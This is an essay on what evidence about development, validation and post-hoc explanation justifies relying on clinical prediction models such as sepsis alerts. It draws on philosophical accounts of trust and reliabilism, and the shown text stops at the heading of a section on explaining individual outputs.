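# What evidence about an AI system's development justifies relying on it: the case of clinical prediction models

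## Prediction models, and the kinds of evidence about them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the chance that a patient has a condition or will have some outcome later. These models range from formulas simple enough to work out on paper, using age, blood pressure and a few other facts, to neural networks with millions of parameters. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, and add that very few models ever reach routine practice. A clinician or hospital deciding whether to rely on a model can ask how its developers made and tested it. They can also look at explanations of its individual outputs, which a separate method produces after training. People disagree about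 which kind of evidence deserves more weight.

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that predicts sepsis, the organ failure that can follow when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from each inpatient's electronic record and sends an alert if the score passes a cut-off. The hospital has to decide whether its staff should act on the alerts by drawing blood cultures, measuring lactate and perhaps starting antibiotics in a patient nobody was worried about. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour that treatment is late. But false alerts take up staff time and lead to needless antibiotics, and after enough of them staff stop reading the alerts.

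### How developers make and test a model

A model's usefulness depends largely on choices made before it is fitted. In *Developing clinical prediction models*, Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers first define which patients the model is for, what it should predict, where and by whom it will be used, and what decision it should inform. The choice of patients matters because a model's predictions reflect the risks of the people in its data. For example, data from randomised trials are usually of high quality, but only about a fifth of people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders would qualify for a typical trial, and those who would not qualify have a higher risk of hospital admission with psychosis. A model built on trial patients could therefore underestimate the risk for the patients clinicians see in practice.

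The outcome also has to be defined, which is difficult for sepsis because no single test establishes who has it. Dutta and colleagues tested one sepsis model against three established definitions on the same 198,494 hospital encounters. They measured how well the model ranked patients using the AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition used to train the model, and 0.85 under a definition meant for public-health surveillance. A vendor's brochure that gives an AUROC for "sepsis" without a definition therefore omits a detail that changed the result by up to 0.09 in this study.

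Predictors must be available at the time of prediction and in the setting where people will use the model. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 of which required something that primary care or an ordinary hospital was unlikely to measure. They prioritize predictors with a known or suspected causal link to the outcome, which should generalize better across settings, but do not rule out others.

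Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the outcomes in the data. A logistic regression has one or a few weights for each predictor. A random forest or a neural network can also capture complicated interactions between predictors, but needs data from several times as many patients to do it safely.

The next stage is internal validation, which tests the model on data from the same source as the training data. Testing a model on the same patients it was trained on overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues showed this with data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. The model built on all the data had an AUROC of 0.815. Models built on small samples of these patients had AUROCs from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training data.

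Many developers deal with this by holding back a random portion of patients for testing. Collins and colleagues generally advise against it, because with a small dataset both portions are too small, and with a very large one there is little overfitting to detect. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as bootstrapping. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeats every step of model-building on it. The new model will score better on its own sample than on the original data. The developer repeats this a hundred or more times. The average gap estimates how much the original model's score was inflated, and the developer subtracts it from that score.

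External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, write that internal validation assesses reproducibility and overfitting, while external validation assesses whether the model transfers to new patients and benefits them. A single good external result does not validate a model permanently, because performance varies between hospitals and over the years. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the reporting checklist for such studies, state that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model.

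Even a model that predicts well everywhere might change nothing if doctors have already noticed the patients it flags, so researchers have to study its effect in use. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai hospital with 256 sepsis patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The share who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait for antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, although the model had an AUROC of 0.93, so a high ranking statistic does not imply a large benefit. Studies like this are scarce. Of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three examined clinical outcomes in real use.

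### Discrimination and calibration

The AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Calibration is a separate property, and measures how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients to whom it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome.

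Two models can rank patients identically but predict very different risks. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients in three groups, and Model B predicts twice the risk that Model A does for every patient.

| Patients in group | Number who develop sepsis | Risk given by model A | Risk given by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 1% | 2% |
| 150 | 15 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 80% |

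Doubling leaves the order of the patients alone, so both models have the same AUROC, about 0.85. But model B predicts 86 cases where 43 occur. Say the hospital has decided that treatment is worth its harms once the risk reaches 15%. With model A, staff treat 50 patients, of whom 20 would develop sepsis. With model B they treat 200, of whom 35 would. The extra 150 patients had a true risk of 10%, below the line that the hospital itself drew. (Model B does lead staff to 15 more cases. The hospital could have had those from model A by lowering its threshold, and would then have known what it was doing.)

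*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. A version of the Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 identified 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the Framingham model identified 206.

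Miscalibration of this simple kind is easy to correct once found, but internal validation hardly ever reveals it, because the average prediction matches the average outcome in the hospital that supplied the data. It appears when the model is used elsewhere, for example when a model from a university hospital with many severe cases is used in a regional one with fewer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that evaluators concentrate on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, meaning whether using the model leads to better decisions on average. Yet calibration is the measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery. Some scores are not probabilities at all. In the system that Dutta and colleagues tested, a score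 of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

### Overfitting, leakage and shortcuts

A model can have a good AUROC for bad reasons, the most familiar of which is overfitting. When a model has too many adjustable parts for the number of patients, training fits them to chance patterns in the sample, as with the ten columns of noise above. Such a model ranks new patients less well, and the risks it predicts for them are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

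Leakage occurs when the data include information that nobody would have at the time of prediction. Hospital records contain a lot of such information, because staff add diagnosis codes at discharge and write some notes days after the event. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that the previous version of its model for predicting deaths in intensive care used each patient's total length of stay, which is known only after the stay ends. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), ten models of different types all reached an AUROC of about 0.89. When the researchers removed two inputs that reflected an existing diagnosis, all ten lost about 0.05 and ended up within 0.005 of one another, so the choice of algorithm had made almost no difference.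 Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields.

The plainest form of leakage in sepsis prediction is including data from after the sepsis has begun, which *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists among the errors to avoid. A subtler problem arises when a model uses information that is legitimately available but comes from a clinician's own suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a product used at hundreds of US hospitals, had antibiotics among its predictors. An alert that goes off because a doctor has just ordered antibiotics may well be correct, but it doesn't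 help the doctor. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes this problem from leakage and points out that a warning's "lead time" may include time after staff have started to recognise the illness.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. *SHORTKIT-ML* gives the example of a model that treats a chest drain on an X-ray as a sign of a collapsed lung. The drain is the treatment, so a model that depends on it will do worst on untreated patients. In another case, which scanner was used predicted the hip-fracture labels perfectly. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a hypothetical early-warning system that gets excellent results in its home hospital by relying on local habits, such as how often staff order blood tests and check vital signs.

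These faults require different checks. Internal validation, done properly, exposes overfitting but not leakage or shortcuts, because the held-back patients' records contain the same leaked fields and reflect the same hospital habits. Testing at a second hospital will expose a shortcut if that hospital has different habits. It can still miss a leak if the researchers extract the data in the same way, because a discharge code, for example, reveals the diagnosis at both hospitals. The surest way to find a leak is to check when each input entered the record.

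### The record, the figure and the explanation

That list of inputs is part of the model's development record, which covers where the data came from, how developers trained the model and how they designed its validation. (Some writers call this provenance information.) A performance figure such as "AUROC 0.85" is a result of the validation and is separate from the record. Readers need the record to know what the figure means, as the sepsis definitions and the leaked inputs both illustrate.

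A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Three kinds turn up constantly in medicine.

Heat maps are used with models that analyse images. A neural network that classifies X-rays computes many intermediate maps, each showing where a particular pattern occurs in the image. Class activation mapping (CAM) weights each map by how much it contributes to the diagnosis, adds them up and overlays the sum on the X-ray in colour. Grad-CAM, a later variant, calculates the weights from the network's gradients, so it works on more types of network. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* describes Grad-CAM as a widely used tool for auditing medical imaging models.

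LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation of the model's prediction for that patient.

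SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the model's input features. In a made-up case, the average predicted risk of sepsis is 4% and the model gives one patient 22%. SHAP might add 9 percentage points for a raised lactate, 6 for a fast heart rate and 4 for age, and subtract 1 for a normal temperature, which accounts for the 18-point difference. Each feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added to those already included, averaged over the possible orders of adding them.

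In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) accept that post hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, though they think the methods are valuable. The 9 points for lactate describe the model's output, so they would be the same even if the model were wrong about the patient.

British guidance draws a similar distinction. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in a workbook of the same title, set out the guidance's distinction between "process-based" and "outcome-based" explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the people responsible followed good practice in designing and using the system. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind one particular result in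 everyday language. These categories correspond only roughly to development records and post-hoc explanations, because process-based explanation also covers matters such as who in the organisation is accountable, and an outcome-based explanation could come from a model simple enough to need no separate method. The guidance calls both of them explanations, so people who argue over whether medical AI "needs explanation" can want different things.

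### Reliance, trust and warrant

The word "trust" raises a similar problem. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her as a patient trusts a longtime doctor. In the philosophical accounts Hatherley reviews, trust requires the other party to have some goodwill or an obligation for which they can be held to account, and software has neither. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, objects that such arguments carry over expectations from human relationships without showing that they apply to AI.

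A thinner notion of trust avoids the dispute. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) accept Hatherley's point that an algorithm holds no commitments. They adopt an account from Ferrario and colleagues on which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable. Reliance alone means acting on the output while still questioning whether one should. On this account, the hospital must decide whether staff may act on its sepsis model's alerts and, separately, whether they may stop checking them. The second decision needs better evidence than the first.

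Evidence here means what makes reliance reasonable, or warranted, and a feeling of confidence is no guide to that. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes that a user's trust is warranted if it would change when someone made the model worse at its job. If not, something other than the model's quality is causing the trust. Ferrario applies a related standard to how people form beliefs. A degree of belief in a system's trustworthiness is justified when it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce beliefs in line with how trustworthy systems really are. Feelings of trust can fail such tests badly. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and others in which placebo explanations, which gave no information about the recommendation, could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

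### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Probability theory has a standard way to put this in numbers. Call a model *sound* if acting on its outputs in this hospital does more good than harm, and *flawed* otherwise. (That is crude, since models are better or worse by degrees, but it will do.) A piece of evidence supports reliance to the degree that it is likelier to turn up for a sound model than for a flawed one. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it goes into Bayes' rule:

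posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are another way of writing a probability: 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the hospital starts with a 50% belief that its sepsis model is sound. It looks at explanations of the model's alerts and finds them plausible, with lactate and heart rate ranked highest. If this happens with 90% of sound models and 80% of flawed ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and the hospital's belief should rise to about 53%. Suppose instead that the model has passed a well-run external test, which 90% of sound models pass and only 20% of flawed ones. The ratio is then 4.5, and the belief should rise to about 82%. The rate for sound models is the same in both cases, so the test is stronger evidence only because fewer flawed models pass it. A placebo explanation, which comes out the same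 whatever the model is like, has a ratio of exactly 1 and should not change the hospital's belief.

The same invented figures give a different picture when the news is bad. An *implausible* explanation turns up for 10% of sound models and 20% of flawed ones, which takes the hospital from 50% down to 33%. So a kind of evidence can be nearly worthless as reassurance and still be worth having as a warning. (A failed external test takes it down to 11%.)

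If the hospital has both a plausible explanation and a passed test, and the two are independent, it can multiply the ratios and arrive at a probability of about 84% that the model is sound. But the two may well not be independent, in which case the hospital needs to know how often sound and flawed models that have *already passed* the test produce plausible explanations. If both do so 90% of the time, the explanation adds nothing and the probability stays at 82%. But the flawed models that pass might mostly rely on a shortcut that happens to work at both hospitals, which a heat map would often show. If only 45% of those models produced plausible explanations, against 90% of the sound ones, the probability would rise to 90%. Both cases are consistent with the overall figures of 90% and 80%, so the hospital cannot tell from those figures which one it faces.

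## The case for putting development and testing first

Doctors use many treatments that nobody can fully explain, because trials and long experience have shown that patients benefit. Several philosophers think hospitals should judge prediction models in much the same way, giving more weight to how developers made and tested a model than to explanations of its outputs. They disagree about what evidence hospitals need. The medical ethicist Alex John London thinks tested accuracy is enough. Juan Manuel Durán and his co-authors treat accuracy as one of several signs that an output comes from a reliable process. Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning argue that a doctor cannot interpret an accuracy figure without knowing about the people and organisations behind it.

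### Tested accuracy

London's 2019 argument begins with the reason people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold a given load, and the explanation is informative because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. London argues that medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Patients would have been worse off if their doctors had waited to learn how these drugs work before prescribing them.

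He next argues that convincing mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results appeared in 1991, is another example. Cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats, so it seemed obvious that they would prevent deaths. In this comparison, the researchers included only patients whose extra heartbeats one of the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

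London argues that machine-learning models are in the same position as such drugs. They capture associations in data that may not be causal, and nobody can follow how a large model reaches an output. Finding out which associations a model uses does not make them causal, and may even tempt doctors to treat a feature that merely accompanies the outcome. London adds that experienced clinicians' judgement is often just as opaque and harder to test. He concludes that relying on a model has to be justified by testing, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models will harm patients unless something offsets the extra errors.

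He uses "testing" to mean much more than reporting one figure. He wants regulators to restrict each model to the tasks for which tests have established its accuracy, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. He also wants tests on several datasets and trials that compare the model with usual care on outcomes that matter to patients. The heart-rhythm trial especially supports the demand for such trials, because people had taken an intermediate measure, the suppression of irregular heartbeats, as a sign of benefit. An AUROC is also an intermediate measure, and in the Thai sepsis trial a model with a high AUROC brought only a small gain in practice.

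Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanations. A heat map on a chest X-ray marks an area, but the doctor still has to guess what in that area affected the output, and will probably guess whatever she would have looked for herself. They do not think current explanation methods can justify relying on a single prediction. They recommend thorough validation in many different populations, and would keep explanation methods for developers and auditors looking for faults in a model as a whole.

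A patient in hospital today benefits from a correct prediction whether or not anyone can explain it. An explanation may still help future patients, because researchers who know why something works can often make it work better. For example, once they understood how aspirin acts on blood platelets, they could work out that a low daily dose is enough to prevent clots. But this reasoning applies to today's patient only if she resembles the people the model was tested on. If she doesn't, her doctors urgently need to know whether the model will work for her, and they can't tell from its accuracy in the test.

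The main objection to relying on accuracy alone is that the figure always describes a particular group of patients. In an invented example, a skin-cancer model classifies 92% of moles correctly on light skin and 65% on dark skin. In a test on 900 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned patients, it gets 893 right, so the vendor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 89%. In a hospital where half the patients have dark skin, the same model would be right about 79% of the time. In both settings, it would be wrong for 35% of dark-skinned patients.

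Even a medical device much simpler than an AI system can be less accurate for patients unlike those it was tested on. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, give the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the finger. Researchers had tested the technology in a mostly white community. A study published in late 2020, when hospitals were using oximeters to decide which covid-19 patients were in danger, found that the devices often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that belief in any algorithm's output is justified by the model's reliability in the setting where people use it, which is often lower than its accuracy on a carefully prepared test set.

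London can fairly reply that he never proposed using a model outside the conditions of its tests, but a hospital has to read the development record to know what those conditions were. The comparison with drugs, followed through, also leads back to that record. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, begin by asking what the comparison can prove. Drugs and models are both opaque and both lack a theory, but this is weak evidence that randomised trials, which work for drugs, must work for models, because opacity is not what makes trials work for drugs. The inference resembles the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument in 1785 that other planets may well have living creatures on them because they resemble the Earth in several ways. Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison is useful as a source of ideas for research, since researchers could find out what makes drug testing succeed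 and build something equivalent for models.

Ratti and Zuchowski answer, drawing on London's earlier work with Jonathan Kimmelman, that drug testing produces information as well as drugs. A molecule becomes a treatment only when researchers have established the dose, the timing, which patients should and should not take it, and what result to expect. For a model, the equivalent information would include its intended use, the conditions under which it works (its users, hardware and data sources), and the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them. They draw many of these items from reporting checklists such as TRIPOD+AI. A doctor can use this information to compare her ward with the test conditions, as she would compare her patient with the people in a drug trial.

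Trials of this kind are possible. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which researchers assigned 80,033 women having mammograms either to two human readers or to one human reader with an AI system. In the first results, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and staff in the AI group had much less work. But the results of a model trial may apply in fewer places than those of a drug trial, because a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratories and record-keeping habits, while an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital.

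### Signs of a reliable process

Computational reliabilism is a theory of when it is reasonable to believe an output that nobody can check step by step. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to read, let alone verify. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. On their theory, a researcher is justified in believing a reliable simulation's result even if she cannot follow the calculation. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adds that reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs and not just a track record of doing so,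 so a lucky run does not make a bad machine reliable.

Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable, so it would not help a hospital choose a model. Durán and Formanek add the condition that anyone who claims a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons, and the methods that supply those reasons must be reliable too. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is only as reliable as the program that generates them. Each method must therefore be supported by another, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

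Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses and argue that, if it is reliable, staff are justified in believing a dose is right without an explanation of how the system calculated it. The explanation would come from a second algorithm that is no easier to check than the first, so in their view it would only move the opacity to that algorithm. This argument against explanations is weaker than it seems, because if testing can justify belief in a dosing algorithm that nobody can follow, it can do the same for an opaque explanation method.

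Durán and Jongsma also point out that a justified belief does not determine what to do. Two doctors who put safety first may accept a model's finding that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis but act on it differently. One gives antibiotics immediately, and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

The theory is only useful if people can recognise a reliable system from the outside. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence, and later work has added others. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024), which is about comparing faces and voices in criminal cases, groups these "reliability indicators" into technical, scientific and social ones. The table lists the main indicators and where a hospital would find them.

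| Indicator | What it involves | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that the software correctly computes what its designers intended | Development record |
| Validation | Comparing outputs with what really happened | Development record |
| Robustness analysis | Checking that performance holds up across varied data | Development record |
| Representative data | Training and testing on people and conditions like those in use | Development record |
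| Software quality | Code review, version control, well-tested components | Development record, if the vendor discloses it |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists' judgement of the design and the results | Partly in the development record |
| History of use | Successes and failures of earlier implementations | Mostly outside it |
| Scientific basis | Reasons to think the inputs carry information about the outcome | Medical literature |
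| Social scrutiny | Peer review, standards, certification and open debate | Outside it |
| Transparency | Some account of the model's inner workings | Post-hoc explanations, or a model simple enough to read |

The development record supplies about half of these indicators. Transparency is on the list because Durán and Jongsma accept that it can add to the case for a model, though they deny that it is sufficient. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a further indicator, how well people and the system perform together.

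Durán and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough to justify relying on a system. In 2016, for example, Wu and Zhang presented a neural network that separated criminals from non-criminals by their faces, with a reported accuracy of just under 90%. Durán and colleagues reject it mainly because no credible theory connects faces with crime. An explanation method would not have exposed this problem, because it could have listed the facial features that mattered, such as the curve of the nose. Durán and colleagues also observe that the photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and those of non-criminals from the web, so the network could have learned to tell the two sources apart.

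London could accept the objection about the photographs but not the one about theory. On his view, a missing theory is normal in medicine, and the network fails because nobody tested it on pictures of both groups from the same source. The difference would matter for a model that passed a good test although no one could explain why it should work, such as one that predicted kidney disease from photographs of the retina. Durán and colleagues describe the scientific indicators as capturing a prior belief about whether the task is possible, which suggests a compromise. In the earlier invented example, passing an external test raised the hospital's belief from 50% to 82%. If the hospital starts at 5% because the task looks impossible, the same test raises its belief to only 19%. A model without a theory would then need more testing, but would not be ruled out.

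The most serious difficulty for computational reliabilism is that its indicators have no weights. Durán and Formanek rank expert judgement below verification and validation, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic, but they don't say by how much. Durán and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to decide. One evaluator may prefer the most accurate system, another the one with more representative data, and another the one that outside researchers have examined most closely. If a vendor keeps part of the development secret, the few remaining indicators can determine the verdict, which Durán and colleagues call the "tyranny of the few".

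Overlap between indicators makes this worse. Suppose a model does well on five indicators, each of which is twice as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. If the five are independent, a hospital that was 50% sure the model was sound should now be 97% sure. But if they all depend on one dataset from one university hospital, they may amount to little more than a single piece of evidence, which would make the hospital only 67% sure. Someone would have to measure how often sound models and flawed models do well on each indicator and each combination of indicators.

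Ferrario's account of justified belief shifts attention from the model to the people who assess it. Their assessment ends in a degree of confidence that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it continues to meet the standards of accuracy, safety, fairness and so on that its designers set for that use. There is also an objective chance that it does. Ferrario pictures a company that installs many copies of a system in different hospitals, each copy starting out equally good and then changing in its own surroundings. If *c* is the assessors' confidence, *r* is the objective chance and *ε* is the error one is willing to tolerate, an assessment is close enough when

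|*c* − *r*| ≤ *ε*

An assessment process is reliable if a high proportion of its results tend to meet this condition. Suppose the chance is 0.7 and the tolerance is 0.1. A hospital committee that ends up 75% confident is close enough, while 95% would be too high. But the committee's 75% confidence is justified only if its procedure usually comes within 0.1 of the chance, and not if it got close by luck because a good sales presentation impressed its members.

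On this view, good weights are those that lead assessors to the right level of confidence across many models. As Ferrario acknowledges, the objective chance is generally unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from how systems have fared. A single hospital has probably not bought enough models to learn much about its own judgement this way.

### Which process has to be reliable?

Any theory that appeals to reliable processes faces what philosophers call the generality problem. We can ask how often a *type* of process gives the right answer, but each belief comes from a single event, and that event belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who sees a maple tree and believes it is a maple. Beliefs formed by sight are in general fairly reliable, and those formed by seeing the characteristic shape of a maple leaf are more reliable. But if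 the person is looking through a solid, transparent barrier, the belief is also about the species of a tree behind a solid barrier, and beliefs of that type are generally unreliable.

A sepsis alert raises the same difficulty. Suppose the alert concerns a woman on dialysis in a surgical ward, and the hospital has checked 2,000 earlier alerts against the patients' outcomes. The figures are again invented, and the last column shows a 95% confidence interval.

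| Type of alert | Alerts checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert from this model | 2,000 | 600 | 30% (28–32%) |
| Alerts in surgical wards | 400 | 60 | 15% (12–19%) |
| Alerts in surgical wards for patients on dialysis | 40 | 14 | 35% (22–50%) |

All three rows describe the model correctly, but they support different levels of confidence in this alert. The narrower groups resemble the woman more closely but contain fewer patients, so their estimates are less certain. With enough narrowing, the group contains only her. The "reliability" of the process is then either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the alert is right, which is what the doctor wanted to find out.

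Reliabilism does not determine which row to use, but statisticians and doctors make such choices routinely. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group for which there are enough data and some reason to expect different performance. Dialysis patients might qualify as a group because dialysis changes several of the blood results that a sepsis model uses. If the development record shows that the developers excluded these patients, then neither the 30% nor a good AUROC from the original test is much evidence of how well the model works for this woman. The generality problem therefore does not defeat the case for testing, but it does mean that a claim that a model is reliable is incomplete unless it specifies the patients, the setting and, as the three definitions of sepsis illustrated, the outcome.

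It may also need to specify the user. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that Durán and Formanek were wrong to treat the computation alone as the reliable process, because a belief also depends on how somebody reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output contributes to an unreliable process in one person and a reliable one in the other. The same problem arises in hospitals, where a nurse could easily mistake a sepsis score of 60 for a 60% risk. A test that only compares the model's outputs with patients' outcomes would not detect this mistake.

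Schmidt and Blatt also think that how reliable a process must be depends on what is at stake. A model that helps decide who gets a reminder letter can be wrong more often than one that helps decide who gets intensive care. Neither the number of correct outputs nor any list of indicators can determine how reliable a process must be.

### Who stands behind the figure

Theunissen and Browning think computational reliabilism is essential for building accurate systems but concentrates too much on what engineers do in the laboratory. They cite a Google system for reading retinal photographs that did well in testing but became a burden to nurses in clinics. They think doctors need an *institutional explanation*, which covers what the developers were trying to achieve, which patients and measures they chose and why, how clinicians took part, how the system performed in real use, and who will check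 it in future.

They argue that both accuracy figures and post-hoc explanations depend on an account of how the model was developed and tested. Before relying on a post-hoc explanation, a doctor needs some reason to think that the method behind it represents the model faithfully, and enough background to understand its output. The explanation cannot provide either. An accuracy figure has a similar gap, because somebody chose the patients, decided what would count as a correct answer, and picked the measure. A doctor who doesn't know about those choices cannot tell whether 90% is good, or whether it will hold on her ward. In both cases she has to go back to the people who made the choices, and she needs grounds for thinking that they are competent.

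People can misunderstand what a model predicts. One pneumonia model, for example, rated people with asthma as low-risk because they routinely received more intensive care. Theunissen and Browning also describe a friend who had gone through gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors urged her to have another round because an AI system predicted that it would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not tell her how developers had trained the system, for which cancers it was most reliable, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She was weighing a lower risk of recurrence against more misery, and the prediction addressed only the risk of recurrence, with no indication of how much to trust it.

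Some of the choices behind a model are also value judgements. Whether software should send a sepsis alert at a 5% or a 15% risk depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to give needless antibiotics. No performance statistic can settle this, and a hospital that uses the vendor's cut-off also accepts the vendor's judgement of how the two harms compare.

An institutional explanation also has to cover what happens after a system is adopted. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although no one had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the original reasons for using the algorithm no longer held, because the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed and doctors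 had better evidence of their own, but the algorithm was the same. Theunissen and Browning therefore want developers to say in advance when they will audit a system and what might lead them to replace it.

However, the claim that everything depends on the institution goes too far. Theunissen and Browning support it with a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her example, a consent form reassures a patient before an operation only because she already trusts the medical profession, with its long training and licensing boards. This may well describe how trust comes about, but people can trust institutions that don't deserve it. The hospital needs good reason to rely on the model, and it can get much of this without knowing anything about the developers' values. Its own analysts can run the model on last year's patients and compare the predictions with what happened, choosing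 the patients, the outcome and the measure themselves. They then depend on the quality of their own data and analysis, but much less on the vendor.

A hospital that cannot do this has to judge the model from the vendor's account, and vendors want to sell their products. A statement that the company "worked closely with clinicians" is evidence only to the extent that makers of flawed models are less likely to write it, and little stops them. Details that outsiders can check are better evidence. A company that names the hospitals where it tested the model, gives the results for each one and publishes the date of the next audit takes a risk, because outsiders could discover false claims or poor results. The company can still choose which tests to describe.

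The usual remedy is to have someone else check the model. Ferrario notes that a doctor cannot run thousands of tests before acting on a prediction, and that most users have to depend on third-party certificates and audits. Schmidt and Blatt reach the same conclusion and call for institutions that divide the work. But the hospital then needs grounds for believing the certifier, so the problem of Durán and Formanek's chain returns. A certifier that only reads the vendor's documents can confirm that they are complete and consistent, but will not discover tests the vendor left out. One that runs the model on patients the vendor has never seen can find out whether it works on them, and a hospital with similar patients can use the result directly.

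## The case for explaining individual outputs

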